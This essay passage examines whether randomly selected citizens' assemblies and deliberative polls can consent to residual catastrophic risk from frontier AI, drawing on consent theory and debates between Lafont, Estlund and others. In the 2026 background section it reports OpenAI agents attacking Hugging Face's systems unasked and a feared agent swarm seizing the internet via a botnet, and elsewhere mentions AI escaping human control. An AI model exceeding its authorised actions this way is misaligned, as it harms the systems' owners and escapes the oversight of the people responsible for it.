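# Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls as a way of consenting to AI risk

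## Mini-publics and the question of who accepts AI risk

A mini-public is a group of citizens, chosen by lottery, who learn about a public question and deliberate on it together. Public authorities have convened mini-publics on subjects including abortion, drug policy and urban planning. By November 2021, the OECD had counted almost 600 citizens' assemblies, the best-known kind, according to DemocracyNext's *AI governance*. Several writers now want to use mini-publics for questions about artificial intelligence. The hardest task they could give one is to decide whether everyone should bear some risk of an AI catastrophe in return for AI's benefits, and how much risk.

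The companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier developers, say that their own products carry some risk of catastrophe. For the most part, they also decide how much of that risk is acceptable. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told prospective investors in its 2026 IPO filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nearly a third of the 335-page filing deals with risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A share prospectus is weak evidence of how large a danger is, since companies that go public routinely list whatever might go wrong. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a similar admission in his own essays. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026 that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero", though he thinks the right choices can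 make them very small.

### What safeguards leave over

A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control, or extinction. Residual risk is the risk that remains despite all the safeguards in place, such as tests before release, filters against dangerous requests, and security around the model.

Even a small risk that remains after safeguards can be serious. Suppose that a new model without safeguards would have a 2% chance of causing human extinction, and that safeguards cut this chance by nine tenths, to 0.2%. With about eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 16 million lives, although in reality either no one or everyone would die. Better testing might show that the true figure is 0.1% or 1%, but not whether even 0.1% is acceptable. That depends on what the model is good for, who benefits, and how much people care about future generations.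 A judgment about how much risk is acceptable can be expressed as a risk ceiling, which is the highest probability of a stated harm that a person or body is willing to accept for a stated benefit.

Someone decides how much risk is acceptable even when no one announces a limit. A company that releases the model accepts the 0.2% risk for everyone. A government that forbids the release also chooses for everyone, since the model might have helped to cure diseases. Amodei feels strongly about that possible loss; his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later.

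Amodei also objects to picturing AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because developers and governments can change the odds. This is a fair objection to asking citizens to accept or reject a single number. But someone must still decide how much delay and expense to put into lowering the odds, and when to stop, which is also a decision about how much risk to accept. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Amodei asserts more than he argues that careful operation can bring the risk down to an acceptable level, and that Anthropic's best practice is still "woefully inadequate".

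At present, AI developers decide much of what risk is acceptable through their own policies. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, as its framework for managing potential catastrophic risks, with safeguards proportionate to the risks identified. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced that the company's model Astra had reached the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. By then, OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, as its models approached or crossed thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company presented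 the revision as a tightening, and it may well be one, but the same company set the threshold, judged that its model had crossed it, and is now revising it. The threshold also describes what a model can do rather than setting a limit on risk, and whether the safeguards are good enough for release remains a separate judgment.

### The main kinds of mini-public

*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) traces decisions by randomly chosen citizens back to ancient Athens and dates the present revival to the 2010s. The members of a mini-public are chosen by lottery, a method called sortition. They then deliberate, which means making reasoned arguments about a matter of common concern. Four formats are in common use.

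| Kind | Origin | Usual size | Usual length | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' jury | United States, early 1970s (Ned Crosby); West Germany developed the similar "planning cell" at about the same time | About 12 to 25 | 2 to 5 days | A short report with recommendations |
| Consensus conference | Denmark, 1987 (Danish Board of Technology) | About 10 to 25 | Two preparatory weekends and a public conference of 3 to 4 days | A report that the members write themselves and try to agree on |
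| Citizens' assembly | Canada, 2004 (British Columbia, on electoral reform) | About 40 to 200 | Several weekends, often over some months | Joint recommendations, with votes |
| Deliberative poll | James Fishkin's proposal of 1988; first held in Britain in 1994 | About 130 to 500 | Usually one weekend | Answers to the same questionnaire before and after; no joint recommendations |

A citizens' jury is cheap and quick, but a simple lottery for 20 places has about a 36% chance (0.95 to the power of 20) of missing a group that makes up 5% of the population. For 150 places the chance is below one in 2,000. A consensus conference lets the members decide what to ask the experts, which is useful when the organisers may have overlooked something, but the search for agreement can hide a minority that would refuse the risk outright. A deliberative poll shows the size of that minority. It might find,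 for example, that 40% of members would accept a stated risk before the weekend and 55% after it. An assembly is better for writing a text with conditions, such as acceptance only if an outside inspector can halt training, which a poll cannot produce.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on sortition and deliberation and should turn to the enduring publics that shape how people act together. The objection has some force when the question is consent to AI risk, because an assembly usually dissolves after it reports, while developers release new models every few months, each with its own residual risk.

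### From the invitation to the report

A national citizens' assembly on AI risk might have 100 members, including a 52-year-old warehouse supervisor who has used a chatbot twice.

A future member first hears of the assembly from a letter. The organisers have sent about 20,000 letters to randomly chosen addresses, and most recipients throw theirs away. She replies, mainly because the letter offers a daily fee and travel costs, and fills in a form with her age, sex, region and education. A computer then runs a second lottery to choose a hundred members from the people who replied. It uses stratified selection, a random draw constrained so that the members match the national population on those traits. She gets a place partly because few people with her level of schooling replied.

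The learning stage takes up the first weekends. Members receive a briefing document and hear from witnesses, who might include an engineer from an AI developer, a researcher who expects disaster, another who thinks such fears are exaggerated, and perhaps a doctor who wants AI to deliver new medicines soon. Members can question all of them but can't check most of the answers themselves, so a good deal depends on who chose the witnesses.

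Between the talks she sits at a table with seven other members and a facilitator, who is there to keep the talkative from taking over. The organisers reshuffle the groups between sessions. At the tables, members compare reasons, find out which of their disagreements are about facts, and begin to draft proposals. Her table might propose that no company should release a model above a certain capability level until an independent body has tested it. The whole assembly then amends the drafts and votes on each by secret ballot.

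The assembly's report lists the recommendations with the votes for and against, and often includes a statement from members who disagreed. It goes to the commissioner, which is the government, company or organisation that set up and paid for the assembly. Most commissioners have promised only to reply.

Kyi and colleagues imagine a version of this process for personal data, which they call a consent assembly. Its members would hear from the interested parties, discuss whether they consent to a use of data, and set conditions. One reason they give is that a company often cannot ask everyone its data processing affects. That reason applies at least as well to an AI model that could harm people who have never used it.

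### How the question became pressing in 2026

*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) argued for random selection in AI governance. By the autumn of 2026, people who build AI systems were saying publicly that development was outrunning safety. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a rival, but he was worried about the pressure of the race, as the campaign group Eumans recounts in Eunews. One of his colleagues put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). That is one person's estimate, but it is far from "very small", a view that came from the same company.

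On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for AI models' capabilities to improve more slowly. One reason was that AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps: giving outside evaluators employee-like access to each company, setting common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordinating with authoritarian governments where possible. He added that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that a slower pace would leave time for public deliberation.

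Anthropic immediately committed itself to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge. Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, says the evaluators would check whether a company follows the practices "they claim to be following". He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison is only partly apt, because a bank supervisor enforces rules made by the state. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argue that the labs, by contrast, both engage the evaluators and define the risk thresholds they use, so a rival company or government has little reason to trust the result. Their remedy is a citizens' assembly for the whole of humanity. The criticism applies more to the first step of Amodei's plan than to the plan as a whole. In November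 he proposed legislation with risk assessments, audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself, which would bring lawmakers into the decision.

Governments had shown little wish to take it on. President Trump dismissed the September warnings as exaggerated. Later that month he and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which the companies regulate themselves. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up and funding a standards body. They modelled it on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, but without the federal agency that oversees that body. Austin also quotes Altman's view that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the benefits, and objects that nobody elected him to make that choice.

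She also claims that the vast majority of people would refuse the trade, but the polls she cites do not quite establish this. In them, 57% of Americans favour immediate federal regulation, 63% favour a pause and 86% favour independent safety standards even if they slow development. Someone could hold all three views and still accept a small risk for a large benefit. Frazier (2026) observes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls provide only broad indicators of how people would judge particular proposals, which is much of the appeal of a body that has time to learn and argue.

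Proposals for such a body differ in how much authority they would give it. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants citizen deliberation to be central to international AI governance. Eumans wants it to shape the rules from the start, not only to take place during a delay that a company secures. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists setting advance limits for officials who must act in an emergency among the suitable tasks.

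*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) contains the most detailed scheme. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would serve for two years, after three months of briefing. It would choose three "constitutions", documents that specify the values an AI model should follow, and developers that wanted federal contracts would have to adopt one of them. This would give citizens real influence, but more over the values of AI models than over the risks they pose. A government centre would first analyse the candidate constitutions to ensure that none posed "undue risks", so it would already have judged which risks are undue, the question that a vote on risk would have to settle.

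### Three comparisons with a legislature

Democracies already have bodies that accept risks on the public's behalf. Parliaments permit nuclear power stations and new medicines, directly or through agencies they create. Anyone who proposes a mini-public for AI therefore has to explain what it would add, which depends on how it compares with these bodies in representativeness, expertise and authority.

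Voters choose legislators and can remove them. As a group, legislators tend to be older, richer and better educated than their voters. The members of a mini-public resemble the population much more closely, at least on the traits the organisers control for, but voters did not choose them and cannot remove them. Which kind of representation matters more is debatable when a decision may be irreversible, because removing a legislator afterwards would not undo it.

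Neither legislators nor members of a citizens' assembly start with much expertise in AI risk. Legislators have staff, committees and years in office, but they also have many other subjects to cover and face pressure from parties and donors. An assembly member, such as a warehouse supervisor, spends a few weekends on one subject and does not have to seek re-election. However, she relies heavily on the people who brief her, and specialists' estimates of AI risk differ by large factors.

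The gap is widest in authority. A parliament can pass laws that bind the people who opposed them, whereas a mini-public has only the authority that its commissioner or a statute gives it, and usually it can only advise. Even if its members voted unanimously to accept a risk, it would be unclear whether they had consented for everyone else or had at most authorised the risk, as a body entitled to bind people who never agreed.

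## Whether a random sample can consent on behalf of everyone

Suppose that a national assembly of one hundred people votes 70 to 30 to accept a model with a 0.2% chance of causing human extinction. A warehouse supervisor who votes to accept has agreed to the risk for herself. Her sister, who was never invited to the assembly, faces the same risk without having agreed to it. Whether the vote changes anything for the sister depends on what consent is and whether anyone can give it for another adult.

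### The conditions of consent

Consent makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong someone. For example, a patient's consent makes an operation treatment rather than assault. Consent is valid only if it is voluntary, informed and specific, and the person can normally withdraw it. Kyi and colleagues note that European data protection law similarly recognises consent only if it is free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and that a World Economic Forum report recommends that people also be able to revoke it.

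The supervisor acted voluntarily, since she could have thrown the invitation away and nobody made her vote yes. But the thirty members who refused the risk will bear it anyway, whereas a patient who refuses an operation doesn't have it. So only the majority of the assembly consented, and no one outside it had a choice. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, contrasts individual risks, such as those from a fatty diet, which people mostly choose, with societal risks, such as those from liquefied natural gas plants, which others impose on them. AI risk is also imposed by others, and people can't escape it by moving away, as they could from a gas plant.

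After several weekends of evidence, assembly members may understand their decision more fully than most patients who sign a hospital consent form. People outside the assembly have not heard that evidence. The vote may indicate what they would have thought if they had, but they have still not weighed the risk themselves.

For consent to be specific, the members would have to accept a particular model with a stated risk and stated benefits. That consent would not cover a successor released a few months later, because its risk is different. Kyi and colleagues imagine a start-up that wants to train an image generator on the pictures of people who once agreed to "sharing data with third parties" on several websites. The imagined assembly refuses, because those people could not have foreseen such a use. General consent to "advanced AI" would have the same defect.

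An assembly's consent to AI risk does not meet the requirement that consent be revocable. A volunteer can leave a drug trial, but after an extinction nobody would be left to withdraw consent, and after a permanent loss of control people might regret the decision and have no way to undo it. Adults do consent to irreversible things such as amputations, and a climber may accept a fair chance of death. Assembly members could change their minds until the release, as a patient can until the anaesthetic, but they would be risking everyone's lives, while the climber risks only her own.

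The philosopher David Estlund thinks that even unanimous consent would not be enough to make a policy legitimate. In a passage on "space to change" in *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson* (2011), he objects to holding middle-aged citizens to terms they accepted in college. People reasonably change their views, so a lasting policy needs a justification that will still hold when they do. Estlund has in mind ordinary policies, which a later parliament can usually repeal, and his objection has more force when repeal is impossible.

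### Why nobody can ask everyone

Requiring agreement from every person exposed to a risk would forbid almost everything, yet this rule may follow if only individuals can consent. Robert Nozick raised the difficulty in 1974, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) recounts, by asking how small the probability of a harm must be before imposing it stops violating anyone's rights. If every probability counted, nobody could drive through a town where other people live. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, makes the same point about social contract theories of morality: if they required actual consent, every member of society could veto actions that exposed them to risk. Douglas MacLean's 1980s work on risk and consent dealt with centralised decisions, which an authority makes for people it can't ask one by one.

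It would be just as odd to say that people have no claim against a risk until it harms them. Smith, drawing on Judith Jarvis Thomson's essay "Imposing Risks", considers a "pure" case, in which A exposes B to a danger and B happens to escape unhurt. A bystander could have used force to stop A, and a court might punish A severely. Yet B wasn't injured, so it isn't obvious which of B's rights A infringed, unless B has a right against the risk itself.

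Philosophers have tried to defend a right against having risk imposed on us without forbidding ordinary activity. One proposal is that risks below some threshold violate no one's rights. Another is that people may infringe the right if they compensate those they expose. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) finds serious practical problems in both, and concludes that the right seems doomed without an adequate account of where the threshold lies. Compensation is useless against extinction because no one would be left to pay or receive it.

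A threshold is more promising, but arithmetic alone can't determine where to set it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The second has half the expected deaths (0.0005 against 0.001), but a cautious person might still prefer the first because she especially wants to avoid large disasters. A risk ceiling for AI depends on how cautious people want to be in this way. That is a reason to ask them, but it doesn't by itself show that a hundred people can answer on behalf of everyone else.

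Hansson (2003) argues in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* that everyone has a provisional right not to be exposed to risk, and that others may override this right if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

Driving meets Hansson's test fairly well, because drivers endanger one another and nearly everyone gains from roads. A frontier AI model meets it badly, because its developer exposes the whole world to a danger, while a farmer with no internet connection endangers nobody in return and may gain little. An assembly could demand terms that would bring the model closer to meeting the test, such as wide access to any medicines it helps to find. But a system could meet the test without anyone having agreed to it, so the test concerns whether a risk is justified rather than whether people consented.

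A right against serious risk would also make refusing the risk easier to defend than accepting it. Doody, writing about pandemic lockdowns, considers the view that citizens have a right against a significant risk of grievous harm. If they do, the state may use force to prevent others from imposing that risk. By the same reasoning, a government could stop the release of a dangerous AI system without a vote. Stopping it has drawbacks, including delayed cures, but few people think a patient has a right to a medicine that hasn't been invented yet.

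### What people would agree to

Doctors operate on unconscious patients on the ground that the patients would agree if they could. A deliberative poll might allow similar reasoning about a whole population. James Fishkin, who proposed the method, wants to find out what the public would think if it had a better opportunity to consider an issue. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, point out that the result describes a hypothetical public that is better informed than the actual one. Applied to AI risk, the argument is that if most of a random sample accepted the risk after learning about it, most of the population would have done the same, because the sample resembles the population.

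It is statistically reasonable to infer from a random sample what the whole population would say. If 70 members of a perfectly random sample of 100 say yes, the population's figure is probably within about nine percentage points of 70%. However, the same result implies that roughly 30% would still say no after hearing all the evidence. In a sample of the whole world, that would be about 2.4 billion people. Nobody can claim that they would have consented had they known more, since the poll is evidence that they wouldn't.

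Another difficulty is that most of the people who would say yes have not been asked. A surgeon may rely on a guess about what an unconscious patient would want, but he has to ask her if she is awake. Defenders of the poll can reply that giving eight billion people several days of evidence and discussion before asking them is no more feasible than waking the patient. This is a good reply, and it makes the sample a sensible source of evidence about what informed people would choose, but it does not address the objection that some people would refuse.

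Revel and Pénigaud add that a public's will has no form independent of the procedure that measures it. A member who would prefer a two-year delay might accept a release if the only alternative is a ban. They recommend treating collective judgments as a guide and warn against making binding decisions with AI tools that produce such judgments.

### When refusing would be wrong

States have a version of the same problem. Enoch (2009) observes in *On Estlund's Democratic Authority* that hardly anyone has consented to the state's authority, even in democracies. Edmundson (2011) calls this the "problem of massive nonconsent" and notes that attempts to count tacit or hypothetical agreement as consent have seemed inconsistent with the idea of willing agreement.

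Estlund's answer, which he calls normative consent, depends on whether a person would be entitled to refuse. After a plane crash, for example, a flight attendant might ask an unhurt passenger to follow her instructions so that they can rescue the others. If he refuses for no good reason, then on Estlund's theory his refusal has no effect because it is wrong, and he is under her authority just as if he had agreed.

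Most citizens never had an opportunity to refuse the state's authority. Estlund replies that this matters only if refusing would have blocked that authority, and a wrongful refusal would not have blocked it. He thinks refusal would be wrong because people have a duty to help with an important shared task, which is assuring one another that they will obey the law. To suggest what is at stake, he cites an official estimate that tax evasion in the United States cost $353 billion in 2001. His conclusion covers only democracies that tend to make morally better decisions than chance would.

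A defender of the AI assembly could similarly argue that, because a fair and competent public body would be better than leaving the decision to developers, refusing its authority would be wrong. The supervisor's sister would then be under that authority whether or not anyone asked her. Henry Richardson, one of the critics Estlund answers, doubts that a choice people would face in an imaginary situation can bind them in the real one. It is also doubtful that refusing the assembly's authority would be wrong. Although rejecting every form of public control over a lethal technology would be hard to defend, a person could reasonably refuse to give a hundred strangers the final word.

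Even if that doubt could be answered, Estlund's theory explains why people must obey, as the developer would have to if the assembly forbade a release. If the assembly permitted one, the sister would only have to bear the danger. Estlund notes that permission for invasive acts ordinarily works differently, since someone who refuses sex forbids it, however strange her reasons. He rather doubts that state coercion is like this, but he doesn't dismiss the idea. A lethal risk from somebody else's machine seems closer to a bodily invasion than a tax law does.

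States sometimes expose unwilling people to a risk of death, most obviously through conscription, and some people consider that legitimate. But a government that conscripts soldiers for defence is responding to an existing danger, whereas releasing a risky AI system would create one. The comparison would be closer if a more reckless rival were about to release something worse. Otherwise, normative consent makes a better case for an assembly that limits AI risk than for one that permits it.

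### Representatives chosen by lottery

In *Open Democracy* (2020), Landemore argues that people chosen by lottery can be democratic representatives, just as elected politicians can. Elections favour people with money, connections and confidence, while a lottery gives everyone the same chance of a seat. In a country with 50 million adults, the sister's chance of getting one of the hundred seats was 1 in 500,000, which is tiny but equal to everyone else's. On this view, the assembly represents her whether or not she won a seat, and it doesn't need her consent.

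Cristina Lafont is the best-known critic of giving such bodies power. In the abstract of a 2015 paper, quoted in Equality by Lot's *Lafont* (2020), she claimed that the general use of mini-publics to shape policy would reduce the legitimacy of the whole democratic system. Her main objection is that it would require "blind deference". *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont, 2020) defines this as deferring to someone when you have no reason to expect them to decide as you would have with the relevant information. Her example is a voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin.

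Lafont doesn't count it as blind deference when a voter who knows nothing about monetary policy follows a party whose aims she shares. But a good reason to think the decision-makers are wise doesn't make deferring to them any less blind, since wise people may have quite different values from yours.

Lafont argues that a random sample doesn't escape this objection by resembling the population, because it also reproduces the population's disagreements. Some members think as the sister does and others think the opposite, and unless they are unanimous the sister can't tell which of them will prevail. According to Lafont, people who treat the members as speaking for everyone because they are "like" everyone assume, as populists do, that the people have a single set of interests. She discusses a survey study by James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien, who found that people were more willing to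 accept an assembly's decision if they saw its members as like themselves, even after the researchers controlled for whether they favoured the outcome. But the respondents also wanted enough of the members to share the trait at stake in the decision, rather than just being ordinary citizens.

Lafont also argues that people can't adopt a verdict as their own without knowing the reasons for it. Her example is the gene editing of human embryos, which a majority might approve because they think it is harmless or because they think its benefits outweigh its dangers. These reasons have different implications for other questions. The seventy members who voted for the AI model could have equally mixed reasons. Some may believe that the true risk is far below 0.2%, others that new medicines are worth the risk, and others that a rival country will build the model anyway. If the sister simply accepts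 the result, she doesn't know which of these claims she has accepted.

People who impose a decision on their equals owe them reasons that address their actual views, even mistaken ones. Citizens can't ignore each other's views the way scientists can ignore a refuted theory. Lafont worries that a mini-public lets the majority avoid giving these reasons. She imagines a proposal that 65% of voters would have supported, but that receives 80% because people without an opinion follow the assembly's advice. This makes its opponents look much more isolated than they are.

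### Replies to Lafont

Equality by Lot's *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024) answers that decisions need not take the public by surprise, because an elected chamber could check a chamber chosen by lottery and expose its proposals to scrutiny. The blog concedes that this addresses only part of what Lafont means by "blind". Someone outside the chamber can follow every session and still have no reason to expect the decision to reflect her values.

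Lafont goes too far when she claims that a citizen has no more reason to expect to agree with an assembly's majority than with its minority.

If seventy members out of a hundred accept the risk, an average outsider would have roughly a 70% chance of agreeing with them after going through the same process. Robert Goodin raises a related case with Lafont, in which a citizen follows the majority because of a proof that, under certain conditions, she will get her way most often with majority rule. Lafont agrees that this citizen isn't deferring blindly. The reasoning works for someone with no particular views about risk, but someone who knows she is far more cautious than average has good reason to expect the assembly to decide against her.

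In *The Possibility of Democratic Participation*, Christiano argues that elected governments also struggle to meet Lafont's ideal, because people disagree in good faith about values and often know little about politics in a society that divides up its work. Goodin asks whether citizens who lose under Lafont's preferred institutions aren't also deferring blindly. Lafont answers that they can contest a decision about fundamental rights in court, where they receive reasons that they can use to reopen the argument later. This is a strong answer for most laws, but no court could reopen the argument after human extinction, whether an assembly or a parliament had made the decision. That is a reason to decide in stages, with time for a challenge before each one.

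Political scientists use "losers' consent" to mean that people whose side lost still accept the outcome as legitimate, which is weaker than moral consent. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tried to encourage it in an experiment that showed 181 online participants decisions that went against their stated preferences, on subjects such as the minimum wage. Those who could explore other people's recorded experiences trusted the process more and considered it more legitimate. A well-run assembly might have a similar effect. But people who lose a vote on the minimum wage can campaign to reverse it. Also, as Lafont remarks about the survey on assemblies, people's perceptions of legitimacy can't settle whether a decision is legitimate.

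Lafont supports using mini-publics to inform voters before a referendum, to help campaigners challenge prevailing opinion, and to explain new or uncertain issues that most citizens have had no time to study. AI risk is plainly one of those issues. But she objects to an assembly deciding such an issue while bypassing everyone else.

### Permission from parliament

A parliament could pass a law that gave the assembly's vote legal force. Lafont takes Jane Mansbridge to think that deferring to a body isn't blind as long as citizens authorise it and can revoke its power. Lafont replies that people who let a dictator make every decision don't live in a democracy just because they can dismiss him later.

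Parliament could meet part of this objection by limiting the risk that the assembly may accept and keeping the power to overrule it before a release. Legislators would then remain answerable to voters, and the assembly would exercise some of parliament's authority. That authority doesn't depend on each citizen's consent, but it has limits. Lafont argues that in a constitutional democracy a decision about fundamental rights isn't legitimate merely because a majority endorses it, and a risk of extinction bears on the right to life. Parliament's authority also ends at the border. Delegation by parliament is the best-established way for a sample to bind other people, but it provides authorisation by one country's institutions rather than consent.

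### Consent assemblies

Kyi and colleagues propose consent assemblies for personal data as an exercise in speculative design, using imagined cases. A regulator or a company would submit a written request describing the proposed use of data, the reasons for it and its possible effects. A neutral body, such as a data protection authority, would run the assembly, whose members could accept the request, reject it, or accept it with conditions. Only recommendations with at least 75% support would go forward, and new members would reconsider the matter when the technology or the law changed. Individuals who disliked the result could opt out.

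In one imagined case, an assembly allows websites to collect data to improve their design, but not to use it for experiments on users or for addictive interfaces. Similar conditions would work well for AI. Members could accept a release only if outside inspectors approved the safeguards, or only to a limited group of users. The written request would also be useful, since a developer would have to state what risk it proposed to impose and what it offered in return.

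A website can leave one person's data alone if she opts out, but someone who refuses an AI risk can only avoid using the model, which won't protect her if it causes a catastrophe. This is a serious loss, because Kyi and colleagues admit that collective consent may erode individual choice, and opting out is one of their remedies. Another is to hold separate assemblies for groups with distinct concerns, such as children. Different groups can have different rules about data, but if the general assembly accepts an extinction risk and the children's assembly refuses it, only one decision can take effect. Giving every group a veto would bring back the paralysis of requiring everyone's consent. Kyi and colleagues also compare their scheme to a trade union, whose members abide by their representatives' decisions but, unlike people exposed to an AI risk, can leave.

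The ability to withdraw consent carries over only partly to assemblies. A new assembly could end a trial release if the developer still controlled every copy of the model. But a developer can't recall a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, after publishing them, and no one could recall a system that had escaped human control.

Repeated votes also increase the chance that an assembly will accept a risk that most of the population would reject. After a rejection, Kyi and colleagues would let the applicant submit an updated proposal to another assembly, which is sensible for data but more dangerous for AI risk. Suppose that 45% of the population would accept a certain AI risk after deliberating. A random assembly of 100 would have about a 13% chance of producing a majority in favour, and a developer with five attempts would have about an even chance of winning at least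 once. That acceptance might be permanent, even though each refusal would last only until the next vote. A 75% threshold would make an accidental acceptance extremely unlikely.

### Children, foreigners and future people

Children have more years to lose in a catastrophe than adults do, and more to gain from new medicines. Kyi and colleagues explain that California's privacy law lets children between 13 and 16 agree to the collection of their own data but requires a parent's consent for those under 13. A parent may agree to a dangerous operation because it could save her child, but not because it would benefit strangers. An assembly that acted as guardian to all children would likewise need to show that accepting the risk was good for the children themselves. It could ask teenagers what they think, but a seven-year-old can't assess an estimate of extinction risk.

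A national assembly doesn't ask foreigners, although they can assess AI risk too. An American one would draw its members from a country with about 4% of the world's population. Theorists disagree about whether everyone subject to a decision should have a say in it, or everyone affected by it, and Lafont sees no need to replace the first principle with the second. The first fits taxes and criminal law, but it fits AI risk less well because an AI system could kill people who were never subject to the laws that permitted its release. A global assembly could include some of these people, but there is no world parliament to authorise its verdict.

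Future people can't take part, and if the decision led to extinction they would never exist to object. Suppose another 80 billion people would be born if humanity survived. A 0.2% risk of extinction then means an expected loss of 160 million future lives, on top of 16 million expected deaths among people alive today. Some philosophers consider the loss of future generations the worst part of extinction, while others deny that anyone is wronged by never existing.

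Any people born after a permanent loss of control would have to live with the result, but Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) complicates their complaint. A major decision changes who meets whom, and so who is born. Someone born under a hostile system might not have existed without its release, and if her life is worth living, it is hard to say that the release made her worse off. One can still think that the people who accepted the risk treated her badly by leaving her with far less freedom than they had.

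An assembly could appoint some members to argue for future people, as a guardian does for a ward. These members wouldn't always argue against taking the risk, since AI might protect later generations from disease or other disasters. But future people couldn't choose or dismiss them.

How much weight future people deserve is a question of values, and *Democratising Risk* (Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, 2021) objects to leaving such questions to a small group of specialists. It criticises the most influential approach to existential risk for relying on a moral outlook that few people share, and calls for democratising the field's policy recommendations. This is a strong argument for public control of decisions about extinction, especially when the alternative is a company's own judgment. But it concerns who should decide, and a democratic decision can still expose people to a risk they never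 consented to.

### What the vote is worth

If the sample, question and information are fair, a vote of 70 to 30 is good evidence of considered opinion. A legislature would learn that most informed citizens can accept a risk of this size and that a large minority cannot. The result would also be a useful check on a developer's untested claims of public support. However, Revel and Pénigaud warn against using collective judgments to rationalise political outcomes after the fact, and a developer or minister who already wanted the release could use 70% approval to justify it.

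The vote can also help justify the decision, though the assembly's reasons matter more for this than its numbers. Its report should explain who gains from the release, why the benefits of further safeguards or delay don't outweigh the drawbacks, and how the majority answers the thirty members who refused. The sister could then examine the argument for herself, as Lafont wants. Estlund sets a higher standard, since he thinks a justification must be open to no possible reasonable objection. Thirty careful refusals suggest that at least one such objection exists. A decision to block the release would have to meet the same standard, and people who might have lived longer with AI's help could object to it.

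The vote counts as permission only from the members who gave it. A government that allowed the release would authorise the risk for everyone else under its laws, as it does when it licenses a nuclear reactor, and its ministers would have to answer for the decision.

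## Choosing the question and the voting rule

The claims a minister can make after an assembly reports depend on the question its members answered. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) had 1,000 Americans submit and rank statements about making AI safe for the public, which produced a list of priorities. No company could cite such a list as permission to release a dangerous model, however many people contributed to it, because the organisers never asked for permission. For a vote to count as consent, even from the members alone, the ballot has to name a risk.

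### Which tasks suit an assembly

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* distinguishes four tasks that people sometimes lump together as AI governance: stating what a society values and how much risk it will bear, diagnosing a technical incident, choosing the response to an emergency, and reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. The post recommends assemblies for stating values and reviewing institutions. It would keep them out of diagnosis because incidents need fast work by specialists and sharing the technical details with so many people may be dangerous.

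There is a good case for letting an assembly say how much risk is tolerable, because specialist knowledge doesn't determine whether a cure for a disease is worth a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, and members can take their time over the question. The post's example, the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, is weaker because its members translated a long-term emissions target that others had set into policies, while members who set a risk ceiling for AI would be choosing the target itself. They would also need many facts, since the danger worth bearing depends on how likely the benefits are and how much a delay would improve safety.

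People with months to think and no career at stake are also well suited to reviewing institutions. But they would depend on others for the technical diagnosis. An assembly judging OpenAI's conduct over the attack on Hugging Face, for example, would need investigators to establish what the agents did and what the company knew. A review also can't supply consent, which has to come before the act. Reviews are useful mainly after near misses, when the next assembly could learn from them whether developers keep to the limits that citizens set.

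### Five forms of the risk question

The simplest question is whether one company may release one model. If the assembly says yes, the commissioner can claim specifically that informed citizens accepted this model with its stated risk. But the commissioner also chooses when the assembly meets and what alternative it considers. If the model is finished and hospitals are waiting for it, a refusal looks wasteful. If the briefing says that a reckless rival will otherwise release one first, members may accept a risk they would have rejected had the alternative been a six-month delay. A developer could also divide one large step into ten small releases, each of which looks harmless compared with the last.

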